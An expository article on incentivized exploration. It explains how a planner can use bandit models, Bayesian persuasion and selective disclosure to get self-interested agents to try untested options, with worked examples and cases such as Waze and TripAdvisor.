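# Inducing Exploration by Recommendation and Selective Disclosure

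## Why self-interested agents explore too little, and how withheld information can help

Incentivized exploration is the study of how to get people to try options of unknown quality when each would rather take the option that already looks best. The field spans economics and computer science, and its usual setting is a website or app that collects users' experiences and advises the next user. A diner who tries an untested restaurant bears the risk of a bad meal alone, but everyone who later reads the review benefits. Diners therefore favor restaurants with good reviews, and an untested one may stay untested even if it is the best in town. Someone who sees all the reviews and controls what each newcomer learns can get diners to try it without paying them or ordering them to.

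*Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) uses the navigation app Waze as an example. Waze calculates routes from the speeds and positions sent by its users' phones, so it has no data on roads where none of them is driving. Its president has admitted that the app sometimes sends a driver down a road because it lacks information about it. The trip then helps later drivers. But drivers who suspect that Waze sacrifices their interests too often will stop using it, so the company has to consider how often it can do this without losing them.

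### Agents, actions and regret

The simplest model has two actions, whose payoffs nobody knows until someone tries them, and a line of agents who arrive one at a time. Computer scientists call the actions "arms" and this family of problems "multi-armed bandits". The planner sees all past choices and results and sends each agent a message. The agent then picks one action, collects a payoff between 0 and 1, and leaves. Each action has a fixed true mean payoff, μ₁ for action 1 and μ₂ for action 2. Nobody knows these means at the start, but the agents and the planner share a prior, meaning the probabilities they assign to the possible payoffs before anyone has tried anything. The prior means are m₁ and m₂, and action 1 is the one that looks better at the start, so m₁ is at least as large as m₂.

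An agent who tries one action does not learn what reward the other would have given. Slivkins (2021) points out in *Exploration and Persuasion* that this missing information makes exploration necessary.

These agents are myopic, meaning that each acts once and gains nothing from what later agents learn. The standard myopic agent is still a perfect Bayesian, who updates the prior correctly on whatever the planner discloses and then takes the action with the higher expected payoff. This is called exploiting. Exploring means choosing an action for the information it produces, which here benefits only later agents.

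Regret measures what the whole line loses. It is the total payoff that T agents would have collected by always taking the better action, minus what they collect in fact:

R(T) = T × max(μ₁, μ₂) − (expected total payoff of the T agents).

Averaging this over the prior gives Bayesian regret. If agents permanently settle on the worse action, each new agent adds the same loss, so regret grows in proportion to T. If a program could choose every action itself, regret would grow roughly as the square root of T, even in the worst case. For a million agents, that is a loss on the order of a thousand, while settling on the worse action can lead to a loss of hundreds of thousands.

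### Why showing everything fails

Full disclosure, the policy of showing every agent all past choices and results, does badly, even though it looks like the obvious way to help people learn from one another.

Suppose first that each action always pays the same amount, and that one action's payoff gives no information about the other's. The first agent takes action 1, and everyone learns what it pays. If it pays more than m₂, the second agent also takes action 1. This reveals nothing new, so every later agent faces the same choice and also takes action 1. Action 2 might be much better, but no agent ever has a reason of their own to try it.

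Suppose action 1 yields either 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, so its prior mean is 0.5. Action 2 yields 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, so its prior mean is 0.4. Under full disclosure, the second agent tries action 2 if the first agent got 0.2 from action 1, but sticks with action 1 if the first agent got 0.8. In the second case, which occurs half the time, no one ever tries action 2, even though there is a 40% chance that it would have yielded 1 instead of 0.8. From the third agent onwards, the average loss is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04 per agent, or about 40 over a thousand agents. A planner who could order the second agent to try action 2 would limit the total loss to 0.5, regardless of the number of agents.

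Noisy payoffs sometimes lead agents to explore, but not reliably. If action 1's payoff varies, a run of bad luck could drive someone to action 2, and later agents would begin to see results for it. Theorem 10 in Slivkins, credited there to Mark Sellke, shows that with full disclosure, the probability that no agent ever chooses action 2 is at least m₁ − m₂, the difference in prior means. The theorem allows noisy payoffs and priors under which the payoff of one action is informative about the other.

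The proof tracks the estimated gap, which is the amount by which an agent who has seen the whole record expects action 1 to beat action 2. The gap starts at m₁ − m₂. New results can change it, but a Bayesian cannot expect it to rise or fall, since anyone who expected a lower estimate tomorrow would lower the estimate today. This makes the gap a martingale, like a gambler's fortune over a series of fair bets. A gambler with a limited number of bets cannot change the average outcome by choosing when to quit. Likewise, if we stop tracking the gap when an agent first chooses action 2, or at the end of the line if none does, its average value is still m₁ − m₂. An agent chooses action 2 only if the gap is zero or negative, so the cases in which nobody chooses it must contribute at least m₁ − m₂ to the average. The gap is at most 1 because payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so those cases must have a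 total probability of at least m₁ − m₂.

This holds in the example, where the estimated gap starts at 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. If the first result is 0.8, the gap rises to 0.4 and nobody ever tries action 2, whereas if it is 0.2, the gap falls to −0.2 and the next agent tries action 2. The two results are equally likely, so the average gap afterwards is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.1, the same as at the start.

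It also shows that the bound can be loose, since the theorem guarantees a failure probability of at least 0.1 when the true probability is 0.5. When the two prior means are equal, the theorem guarantees nothing, although the argument for constant payoffs still applies whenever the first result is above the average. The theorem also doesn't establish that never trying action 2 does harm, because action 2 may be worse. Slivkins closes this gap for independent priors. Agents who have never tried action 2 have based their choices only on action 1's results, so their neglect of action 2 is no evidence about its quality. In some fixed share of cases they are neglecting the better action, so regret grows in proportion to the number of agents. This holds if m₁ is the larger prior mean and each prior leaves some chance of a payoff in every part of the range from 0 to 1.

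### How far the failure extends

The agents so far have been ideal reasoners who each act once. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) relaxes the assumption of ideal reasoning. Its agents start from some initial data on both actions, and each may judge an action to be better or worse than its average result, as long as the judgment stays within a confidence interval around that average. This covers optimists, pessimists, people who give more weight to recent reviews and people who choose partly at random. For any fixed interval width, there is still a positive probability that every agent picks the worse action, so regret still grows in proportion to T. The guarantee of failure is about the same for pessimists, however pessimistic, as for unbiased agents. Optimism helps because optimists are more willing to try an action with little data, and even a small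 fraction of strong optimists produces data that benefits the others. However, optimism removes the problem entirely only if it grows with the number of agents.

More initial data helps only modestly. When the two actions are close in quality, the lower bound that Banihashem and colleagues prove for unbiased agents is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of initial samples, so quadrupling the samples only halves it.

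There are exceptions, and *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) identifies when they occur. The paper studies agents, or a program, that only exploit, in problems where the results of one action may be informative about others. When there are finitely many possible payoff patterns, exploitation can get stuck forever if and only if the problem contains a decoy. A decoy is a pattern of payoffs, consistent with what everybody knows in advance, in which some inferior action has its true payoff and yet is the best one available. In the example above, suppose that action 1 yields 0.8 and action 2 yields 1. The decoy is the world in which action 1 yields 0.8 and action 2 yields nothing. Agents who keep taking action 1 see 0.8 in both worlds, so they can't learn which one they are in.

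No decoy exists if, for instance, the two actions' mean payoffs add up to a known total, because trying one action then reveals the other's mean payoff. Variety among users can also produce exploration. People with unusual tastes try unusual things for their own reasons, and if payoffs depend on tastes in a simple enough way, everyone else can learn from the results. Slivkins and colleagues nonetheless find that exploitation alone fails for most payoff structures that researchers care about. Their theorem establishes only that the chance of getting stuck is above zero, and they say it may be very small. Estimating how much exploitation lowers payoffs in a given market requires data about that market.

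Self-interested agents can explore too little even when each has several turns, although a person who is going to use a service ten times has some reason to experiment on the first visit. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) gives each agent a fixed number of consecutive decisions. One motivating case is users of an AI system who try several prompts for the same task. In the main model, results are noisy and every try takes a little time or effort. For any fixed number of turns, there is a positive probability that agents give up on the better action after a limited number of tries, and Bayesian regret again grows in proportion to the number of agents. This holds whether an agent cares about the sum of the results, the best or the worst. An experiment is worth making only if it could change what the same agent does in the remaining turns.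 Once enough early results for an action have been poor, no outcome of a few more tries could make an agent choose it again, so nobody tries it. The problem disappears in one special case, where payoffs are constant, each agent has two turns, and only the better of the two results counts. The first agent then tries both actions and finds out which is better.

Economists had long studied a different kind of under-exploration. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, survey models in which several long-lived players face copies of the same risky option and watch one another's results. A long-lived player can use new knowledge later, so one playing alone would accept some loss now to gain it. Players in a group explore too little because they free-ride, each preferring to let the others bear the loss. Kremer and colleagues observe that free-riding is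 not a problem in their model, because each agent acts only once. A longer future would give those agents a reason to explore, but it does not stop long-lived players from free-riding. Banihashem and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, remark that learning failures cannot happen among long-lived players, since each could eventually find the best action alone. That is too strong for some of the models in the survey. When only good news can arrive, players who go long enough without a success stop experimenting at the same level of doubt as a lone player would, and the option they give up on may have been a good one.

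Underexploration also differs from herding. In herding models, agents hold private information and see only what others chose, so what some agents know fails to reach the rest. Under full disclosure, everything anyone has learned is public, so agents lack only the knowledge that nobody has produced.

### Persuading a single agent

Telling agents nothing does not help the planner, because every agent who hears nothing takes action 1. Any policy that works must reveal some information but not all of it. The theory of such partial disclosure comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), in which Kamenica and Gentzkow study whether one party can change another's choice purely by controlling what the other learns, when the other is fully rational and knows exactly how the information is being controlled.

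Their leading example is a prosecutor and a judge who both start from a 30 percent probability that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to decide correctly, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction regardless. Without an investigation the judge always acquits, and with a perfect one she convicts 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that an incriminating report is right half the time, which is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts 60 defendants out of 100. She does so even though she knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation, because she cannot do better by acquitting.

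Bayes's rule requires only that the judge's possible final beliefs, weighted by how often she reaches each one, average to her initial belief. Here, 0.6 × 50 percent plus 0.4 × 0 percent is 30 percent. Within that limit, the prosecutor can produce any spread of beliefs he likes. The best spread for him leaves the judge certain of innocence when she acquits and exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting when she convicts.

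A planner who has seen the first agent's result stands in the prosecutor's position towards the second agent. The planner's motive is kinder, since the aim is a better outcome for the line as a whole, but the means are the same. The planner fixes a recommendation policy, a rule that turns the planner's information into a suggested action, and announces it. The policy is incentive-compatible if an agent who knows the rule does best to follow the suggestion. In symbols, for an agent who hears "take action 2",

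E[μ₂ − μ₁ | the planner recommends action 2] ≥ 0,

and likewise with the numbers exchanged for an agent who hears "take action 1". Kremer and colleagues show that only the first of these needs checking. On average over both recommendations action 1 looks at least as good, because that is what the prior implies. If action 2 looks at least as good when the planner recommends it, action 1 must look at least as good the rest of the time.

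A planner facing Bayesian agents loses nothing by only recommending an action, even when it could also show them star ratings, charts or a selection of past results. Suppose three different messages would each lead an agent to choose action 2. The planner can replace all three with the words "take action 2". An agent who hears those words knows that one of the three messages would otherwise have come, and since the agent would have preferred action 2 after any of them, the agent still prefers it. This is a form of the revelation principle, which economists know chiefly from the work of Roger Myerson, and both Kremer and colleagues and Kamenica and Gentzkow rely on a version of it. The reverse replacement can fail, because an agent who is told the specific reason behind a recommendation may follow it for some reasons but not for others.

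The principle that bare recommendations suffice assumes Bayesian agents. Slivkins notes that real people, unlike these agents, may be reluctant to follow advice that comes without evidence, or may resent being singled out to explore. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) adds that when agents affect one another's payoffs, bare recommendations suffice only if the planner can count on them to settle into the pattern of behaviour that the planner prefers.

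### A worked example

Suppose, as before, that action 1 yields 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance and action 2 yields 0.4 on average. The first agent has taken action 1, and only the planner knows the result. The planner would like the second agent to try action 2 even if action 1 yields 0.8. The second agent then gets 0.4 less on average. With the payoffs assumed earlier, each later agent gains 0.08 on average, because action 2 might turn out to yield 1. The experiment is therefore worthwhile if more than five agents follow the second.

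The planner announces this rule. If action 1 gave a reward of 0.2, the planner recommends action 2. If the reward was 0.8, the planner tosses a fair coin and recommends action 2 on heads and action 1 on tails. The recommendation after heads is an over-recommendation, meaning advice to take an action that the evidence so far does not justify for the agent who receives it.

Suppose action 1 paid 0.2 in 50 of 100 separate runs and 0.8 in the other 50. The planner recommends action 2 in all 50 of the runs where action 1 paid 0.2, and in 25 of the runs where it paid 0.8. An agent who hears "take action 2" is in one of these 75 runs and cannot tell which. Across the 75, action 1 pays on average (50 × 0.2 + 25 × 0.8) / 75 = 0.4, the same as the mean of action 2, so the agent is indifferent and willing to follow the recommendation. An agent who hears "take action 1" knows that it pays 0.8 and prefers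 to follow. The second agent therefore tries action 2 in 75 of the 100 runs, compared with 50 under full disclosure.

Agents follow the recommendation to take action 2 because it is usually good advice. Two times out of three, the planner makes it knowing that action 1 is poor, and the agent can't tell these recommendations from the exploratory ones. This limits how often the planner can recommend exploration. Suppose the planner recommends action 2 with probability q after a result of 0.8. An agent told to take action 2 then expects action 1 to pay (0.2 + 0.8q) / (1 + q), which is no more than action 2's expected payoff of 0.4 only if q is at most 1/2. At q = 1 the planner always recommends action 2, so the advice carries no information and the agent ignores it. Slivkins gives the general formula for an action 1 with two possible payoffs. The highest attainable probability that an agent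 takes action 2 is (H − m₁) / (H − m₂), where H is the higher payoff. In this example, it is 0.3 / 0.4 = 3/4. If agents break ties in favour of action 1, the planner has to keep q slightly below 1/2, and the probability can get arbitrarily close to 3/4 without reaching it.

| What the second agent receives | Chance of trying action 2 | Second agent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 0.5 |
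| The result of action 1 (full disclosure) | 1/2 | 0.6 |
| A recommendation under the rule | 3/4 | 0.5 |
| A binding order to take action 2 | 1 | 0.4 |

The last column shows that the second agent bears the loss from exploration. Full disclosure would have been worth 0.1 to this agent, compared with knowing nothing, and the recommendation policy gives up all of that gain for the sake of exploration. The agent is still no worse off than someone who never heard from the planner. An order could leave the agent worse off than that, but no incentive-compatible policy could, because the agent can always ignore advice. The policy also leaves action 2 untried in a quarter of cases, and the planner then has to rely on later agents to try it.

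None of this would work if the bad result for action 1 were 0.45 instead of 0.2. Action 1 would then beat the average of action 2 whatever the first agent had found, and because every agent would know this, no recommendation could persuade them to try action 2. For independent priors in general, Kremer and colleagues point out that the planner needs some chance that an agent who knew the truth about action 1 would choose action 2.

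### Why the planner has to be bound

The calculation assumed that the planner tosses the coin and abides by it. This assumption is called commitment, and it means that the planner cannot depart from the announced rule after seeing the results. Kamenica sets out the order of moves that the theory requires. The planner first sets the rule, and the agent observes it. The state of the world then produces a message under that rule, and finally the agent acts.

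Suppose instead that the planner is free to choose after seeing the result. Action 1 has yielded 0.8, a thousand agents are still to come, and the coin toss calls for recommending action 1. Recommending action 2 anyway would lower the second agent's payoff by 0.4 on average and raise the later agents' combined payoff by about 80. A planner who cares about the total will want to ignore the coin. But the second agent can do the same calculation and will expect a recommendation of action 2 whatever the result. The agent therefore learns nothing from the recommendation and takes action 1. Exploration by the second agent falls from three quarters of cases to none, which is less than under full disclosure. Even a well-intentioned planner therefore needs a way to commit, because concern for later agents makes the planner's promise hard to believe.

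A planner who cannot make binding promises but can prove what happened does somewhat better. After a result of 0.2, the planner shows the proof and the agent tries action 2. After 0.8, the planner would prefer to withhold the result, but an agent who sees no proof infers that it was 0.8 and does not try action 2, so the chance of exploration is back at one half.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that communication without commitment can never gain the sender more than commitment does, so three quarters is a ceiling for this example however the planner and the agent talk. They regard the assumption of commitment as strong but often a fair approximation. A school that adopts a coarse grading scale has in effect committed itself to withholding detail, and so has an agency that publishes its procedure for scoring hospitals. Kamenica explains that the school can know each student's ability before it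 grades, so long as how it turns ability into grades is public knowledge. The planner with the coin likewise needs agents who know the rule and have grounds to believe that it governs the recommendation they have just received.

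## The optimal policy for two actions with certain results

A planner who can persuade only the second agent leaves some cases unexplored, like the quarter of cases in the coin example. Kremer and colleagues worked out the best way to use later agents to explore them when there are two actions, each with a fixed reward. They note that with only two agents, their problem is much like persuading a single agent, and the new part starts with the third. The third agent is in one way easier to persuade, because by then the planner may have seen the rewards of both actions, which makes the planner's advice worth following.

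### The model

Each action pays the same amount every time, so trying it once reveals its payoff. μ₁ and μ₂ now denote the payoffs themselves, and m₁ and m₂ are still their prior means. The payoffs are independent and can take any value in a continuous range. Each agent knows their place in line but doesn't see what earlier agents chose or received. The planner wants to maximize the average payoff across all T agents.

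In Kremer and colleagues' example, action 1 yields a reward between −1 and 5 and action 2 a reward between −5 and 5, with all values in each range equally likely. The prior means are 2 and 0. Under full disclosure, the second agent tries action 2 only if the first agent got 0 or less, which happens one time in six. Otherwise nobody ever tries it. Yet if the first agent got 1, for instance, action 2 has a 40 percent chance of yielding more.

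### What the planner has to decide

The first agent takes action 1 whatever the planner says, because the planner has no information yet. Once somebody has tried action 2, the planner knows both payoffs and recommends the better action to every later agent. This is best for those agents and gives them more reason to follow the recommendation.

For each possible first result, the planner now only has to choose which agent will be the first to try action 2. Kremer and colleagues call this rule a partition policy because it divides the possible first results among agents 2, 3, 4 and so on. Some results may be assigned to no one, in which case nobody tries action 2. Suppose that agent 4 is assigned the results between 2 and 3, and that the first agent got 2.5. The planner then recommends action 1 to agents 2 and 3, action 2 to agent 4, and whichever action turned out better to everyone later.

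An agent who hears "take action 2" doesn't know whether someone has already tried action 2 and found it better, or whether this agent is the one who has to find out. In *Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, Cohen and Mansour (2019) describe the same uncertainty in a driver who follows a navigation app's directions despite a small chance of being sent somewhere to explore.

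For agent t, the advice to take action 2 is incentive-compatible if the gain from the good explanation is at least as large as the loss from the bad one:

E[max(μ₂ − μ₁, 0); μ₁ in an earlier agent's share] ≥ E[μ₁ − m₂; μ₁ in agent t's share].

Cases that don't meet the condition after a semicolon enter the average as zero. The left side is what agent t gains, compared with taking action 1, when the planner already knows both payoffs. The right side is what agent t gives up by being first to try action 2, since an untried action 2 pays m₂ on average. An agent who follows all advice expects m₁ plus the left side minus the right side. If the two sides are equal, the agent expects m₁, the same as from taking action 1 without hearing anything.

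### Why the planner uses each agent to the limit

Suppose that agent 3 would accept a little more exploration, while agent 4 is due to try action 2 after some first results. The planner can reassign a few of those results to agent 3. After the reassigned results, agent 3 tries action 2 instead of taking action 1, and agent 4 gets the better of two known payoffs instead of trying action 2 without knowing its payoff. On average, their combined payoff rises from μ₁ + m₂ to m₂ plus the better of the two payoffs. Nobody else is affected. Under the best policy, the constraint therefore holds with equality for every agent who has another explorer after them.

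The planner also has agent 2 try action 2 whenever the first result is at or below m₂. Action 2's expected result is then at least as good as action 1's, so agent 2 loses nothing on average by trying it, and including these cases makes the advice more attractive.

### Why low first results go to early agents

When the first action's result is above m₂, an agent who tries the second action expects to do worse than by repeating the first, so the planner has to ration these experiments. Kremer and colleagues show by a swap argument that the earliest agents should experiment when the first action's result is lowest.

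Suppose, in the example, that agent 3's share includes first results near 4 and agent 5's includes first results near 2. An agent who tries action 2 loses about 4 on average in the first case and about 2 in the second. The planner can replace some of agent 3's results near 4 with results near 2 that are twice as likely in total. Agent 3's expected loss stays the same, so agent 3 is as willing as before to follow the recommendation.

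Agent 4 does better because the planner now knows both payoffs in twice as many cases. Knowing action 2's payoff is also more useful in these cases, raising a later agent's payoff by 0.45 on average if action 1 yields 2, compared with 0.05 if it yields 4. Agent 5 takes over the results near 4, bears the same expected loss as before, and gains from agent 3's discoveries just as agent 4 does. No agent is worse off, and the total payoff rises. The planner can make the same change to improve any policy whose shares are out of order, so the best policy must have them in order.

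The difference can be large even for one agent. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) gives an example in which action 1 pays anything from 0 to 1, and action 2 pays 1 with probability 10 percent and nothing otherwise. The planner in the paper recommends action 2 to the second agent after any first result below 0.1, and with the same small probability after any higher result. That probability can be at most 1/81, so the second agent tries action 2 in about 11 percent of cases. A planner who instead recommends action 2 after every first result up to 0.2, and never above it, gets the agent to try it in 20 percent of cases. The agent is just willing to follow the recommendation under either rule.

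### The thresholds in the example

The optimal policy is therefore a list of rising thresholds c₂, c₃, c₄ and so on. Agent 2 tries action 2 if the first result is at most c₂, agent 3 is the first to try it if the result lies between c₂ and c₃, and so on down the line. In a population so large that every experiment is worth making, two equations determine the thresholds. For agent 2, who cannot yet benefit from anyone else's experiment, the losses and gains within the agent's own share have to cancel:

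E[μ₁ − m₂; μ₁ ≤ c₂] = 0.

Each later threshold follows from the one before:

E[max(μ₂ − μ₁, 0); μ₁ ≤ cₜ] = E[μ₁ − m₂; cₜ < μ₁ ≤ cₜ₊₁].

In the example, first results between −1 and 1 average 0, the same as action 2's prior mean, so c₂ is 1. By agent 3's turn, the planner knows both payoffs in the third of cases where the first result was at most 1. Action 2 proved better in half of those cases, by about 2.53 on average, so agent 3's gain is 1/3 × 1/2 × 2.53, or 0.42. The loss from exploring after results between 1 and c is (c² − 1)/12, which equals this gain when c is about 2.46. The paper's appendix gives 3.23 for this threshold because its calculation omits the chance that action 2 proved better.

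For later agents, the second equation simplifies in this example to

cₜ₊₁² = cₜ² + [216 − (5 − cₜ)³] / 30.

The formula gives 3.57 for agent 4 and 4.45 for agent 5. For agent 6 it gives a value above 5, the highest possible result of action 1, so agent 6 takes all the remaining results.

| Agent | First results after which this agent is first to try action 2 | Chance of this | Expected payoff under the policy | Expected payoff under full disclosure |
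|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | −1 to 1 | 33.3% | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 1 to 2.46 | 24.4% | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 2.46 to 3.57 | 18.4% | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 3.57 to 4.45 | 14.8% | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 4.45 to 5 | 9.1% | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| 7 and later | none | 0 | 2.60 | 2.25 |

Agents 2 to 5 gain nothing from the planner's knowledge, because they expect a payoff of 2, which they could have had by ignoring the planner. All five exploring agents would have preferred full disclosure, while everyone from the seventh agent on is better off with the policy. The total payoff under the policy overtakes that under full disclosure with the ninth agent.

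Exploration can end sooner, as in another example from Chakarov and colleagues. Action 1 again yields anything from 0 to 1, but action 2 yields 1 with 40 percent probability. The prior means are then only 0.1 apart, and when action 2 is better, it is far better. Agent 2 can explore if the first result is at most 0.8, and agent 3 can explore if it is higher.

### When an experiment is no longer worth it

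With a limited number of agents, the planner does not want to try action 2 after every first result. If action 1 pays 4.9 and only a few agents remain, the small chance of finding something better does not make up for what the explorer would lose. Kremer and colleagues therefore add a cap. When agent t arrives, T − t agents are still to come, and the highest first result after which exploring is worthwhile is the value v that solves

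(T − t) × E[max(μ₂ − v, 0)] = v − m₂.

The left side is the total expected gain to later agents, and the right side is the explorer's loss. The cap is lower for later agents, since fewer agents remain to benefit. Their Theorem 1 states that the optimal policy follows the thresholds for an unlimited population until an agent's threshold exceeds that agent's cap. That agent explores only up to the cap, and nobody explores afterwards.

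With ten agents in the example, agent 2's cap is 2.5, which is above the threshold of 1, so the cap has no effect. Agent 3's cap is about 2.39, slightly below the threshold of 2.46, so agent 3 explores after first results between 1 and 2.39. If the first agent got more than that, everyone stays with action 1. With a thousand agents, the first four explorers do what the table shows. Agent 6 explores after higher first results, up to about 4.69, and nobody tries action 2 if the first result is above that.

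### Why the number of explorers stays fixed

The example needs at most five explorers, agents 2 to 6, whether there are a hundred agents or a hundred million. This is because the total expected loss from being first to try action 2 is fixed. If the agents together are to cover every possible first result, it must equal m₁ − m₂, which is 2 here. Agent 2's share nets out to zero. Each later agent accepts a loss equal to the gain they expect from the planner's knowledge, and this gain never shrinks from one agent to the next, because the planner knows both payoffs in more and more cases. Agents 3, 4 and 5 accept losses of 0.42, 0.55 and 0.59, and agent 6 can accept the rest.

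If α is agent 3's gain, the number of explorers is therefore on the order of (m₁ − m₂)/α. This formula does not depend on the size of the population. Kremer and colleagues present it in Theorem 2 as an upper bound on the last explorer's position. That bound would be 4.7 in the example, but agent 6 still explores there, so the formula is reliable only as an order of magnitude. It still shows that exploration is slow and takes many agents if action 2 looks much worse at the start, or if agent 2 can explore in so few cases that agent 3 has little to gain.

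Only a fixed number of agents miss out on the better action, so the total loss stays bounded and the average loss per agent falls in proportion to 1/T. Agents who knew both payoffs from the start would get 2.6 each on average. The first five agents fall short of this by 0.6 each and the sixth by 0.43, for a total loss of about 3.4. With a thousand agents, the average loss is 0.003 per agent, compared with about 0.35 under full disclosure.

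A planner who could order agent 2 to try action 2 after every first result would do only slightly better, with a total loss of 3.2. Having to persuade people instead of ordering them adds only about 0.23 to the population's total loss, however large the population is. The delay does little harm because the policy postpones the experiments that follow a high first result, which matter least.

### Agents who do not know their exact place

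Few people know their exact place in the line of agents. Kremer and colleagues suggest that drivers know only whether they are travelling before, during or after the rush hour. They model this by dividing the line into blocks. Each agent knows which block they are in and considers every place within it equally likely.

The best policy still uses thresholds, but now only the first agent in each block explores. If a later member were due to explore, the planner could have the first member do it instead. The block's total loss from exploration would be the same, and the members in between would benefit from the result. The constraint also becomes easier to meet, because it only has to hold on average across the block. An agent who hears "take action 2" may be the first member, who bears the loss, or a later one, who benefits from the result.

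Suppose that agents 2 and 3 in the example cannot tell which of them comes first. Agent 2 can then explore after any first result up to 2.80. When they know their places, the two of them together explore only after first results up to 2.46, and with a delay. If agents 2 to 6 form one such block, agent 2 can explore after every possible first result. Kremer and colleagues prove that merging neighbouring blocks always improves the outcome. If agents know nothing about their places, the planner can do everything that a planner who could give orders could do, because each agent then wants what is best for the average agent, as the planner does.

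This hurts whoever is actually first in the block. With agents 2 to 6 in one block, each is right to follow the advice given what they know, but agent 2 gets 0 on average instead of 2. Agents would therefore like to learn their places. Kremer and colleagues note that they may waste effort trying to do so, and that a planner who worries about this can use the stricter policy designed for agents who know their exact places, which gives them no reason to try.

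### Noisy results

If payoffs vary from one try to the next, a single result no longer shows what an action is worth. Kremer and colleagues therefore treat a large batch of agents as they treated a single agent before, giving everyone in a batch the same recommendation. The first batch takes action 1, and the planner records its average payoff. As before, the planner uses thresholds to decide who tries action 2, choosing the second batch if the average is low, the third if it is higher, and so on. Once a batch has tried action 2, the planner recommends the action with the higher average to all remaining agents.

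Larger batches give more accurate averages but require more people to explore. With batches of T^(2/3) × ln T agents, Kremer and colleagues prove that the average loss per agent is at most of the order of ln T / T^(1/3). This bound goes to zero as the population grows, though much more slowly than the 1/T for certain results. For a million agents, each batch has about 138,000 members and there are only about seven batches, so the guarantee is weak until the population is far larger. They leave the optimal policy for noisy results as an open problem.

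Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, attribute the slow rate to the planner fixing the amount of exploration in advance. The total loss then grows roughly as T^(2/3), whereas a planner who adjusts exploration to the results can reduce this to roughly the square root of T. They also object that all agents must hold the same prior and that the planner must know it in detail. The objection holds even when results are certain, since the planner in the example could not have calculated the threshold of 2.46 without knowing exactly what the agents believed about both actions.

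### Where to spend money

So far the planner could offer agents only information. Kremer and colleagues also consider a planner with some money, and conclude that all of it should go to the second agent. With a large enough budget, the planner can pay that agent to explore whenever exploring is worthwhile. With a smaller budget, the planner should pay for as much extra exploration by the second agent as the money allows, and give everyone else recommendations as before.

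They treat this as straightforward and give no proof, but the example shows why it is right. A payment worth 0.42 on average would persuade agent 2 to explore after first results up to 2.46, which was agent 3's threshold without the payment. Agent 3 could then explore up to 3.57, agent 4 up to 4.45, and agent 5 could take the rest. The payment moves the whole schedule forward by one agent. If the planner gave the same amount to agent 3 instead, agent 2 would still stop at 1 and agent 3 would explore only up to 3.34. Paying agent 2 produces information that every later agent can use. This makes the advice they receive more valuable, so they will accept more exploration too.

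In this case, however, the planner would gain little for the money. Getting agent 2 to explore after every first result would require an average payment of 2, and the others' combined gain would exceed agent 2's loss by only 0.23, the amount lost by relying on persuasion.

### Waze and other cases

Kremer and colleagues cite an admission by Waze's president about roads without data as evidence that a company does something like this. A driver sent down one of these roads is like an exploring agent, and the drivers who follow are like agent 7. The remark does not show how often Waze does this, or whether its advice remains good enough on average to be worth following.

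Other sources describe Waze differently. Li and Duan (2025), in *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games*, write that Waze and Google Maps show users all the data they have collected and direct them to whichever path is currently shortest, so drivers explore too little. *Routing server*, a Waze help page based on observation, speculation and some information from staff, notes that the company keeps its algorithm secret. It reports that Waze adds a five-second penalty for each junction on a newly created road and removes it once drivers have produced data there. This penalty steers drivers away from unmeasured roads. The page also encourages users to ignore directions occasionally, because if everyone obeyed, Waze might never learn that another route was better. These accounts are consistent with the president's remark, since an app could avoid new roads in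 general and still send an occasional driver down one, but that remark is the only evidence for Waze as a working example.

Roads also differ from the actions in the model because their payoffs change. A route that was clear at noon may be jammed at five, so one experiment cannot establish which route is best. In Li and Duan's model, conditions on the risky routes change over time and each driver adds to the congestion, so drivers may use the risky routes too much as well as too little. Li and Duan propose showing drivers the latest traffic information when they would otherwise overuse the risky routes, and hiding it when they would underuse them. They prove that this keeps total travel costs below twice the minimum, while always following the shortest path can make them arbitrarily many times the minimum.

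Kremer and colleagues' other main example is the travel site TripAdvisor, which ranks hotels by a secret formula. The first-placed hotel gets 11 percent more bookings a month than the second, even though Kremer and colleagues think neighbours on the list usually differ little in quality. This suggests that people do follow bare recommendations. It is less clear that they do so for the reason in the model, where agents know the rule and work out that following its recommendations is in their interest. Users of Waze and TripAdvisor cannot work this out, because neither company publishes its rule.

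Kremer and colleagues also mention a case in which full disclosure had serious consequences. An Israeli court ordered the government to reveal the results of child liver transplants in public hospitals. The figures were far from statistically significant, but parents overwhelmingly chose to have the operation abroad, and these transplants virtually stopped in Israel. After that, few new results could show whether the early figures had been bad luck. The parents may still have been right to go abroad, since the figures were the best evidence they had.

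### When no policy works

Each step of the optimal policy depends on the one before. Agent 3 follows the recommendation because agent 2 may have tried action 2, and agent 2 follows it because the first result may have been bad. If action 1's reward can never be lower than action 2's prior mean, no recommendation can persuade agent 2 to try action 2. Agent 3 can work out that agent 2 stayed with action 1 and that the planner has therefore learned nothing about action 2, and the same reasoning applies to every later agent. Slivkins proves that, under a suitably general version of this condition, no policy can overcome the same obstacle when results are noisy.

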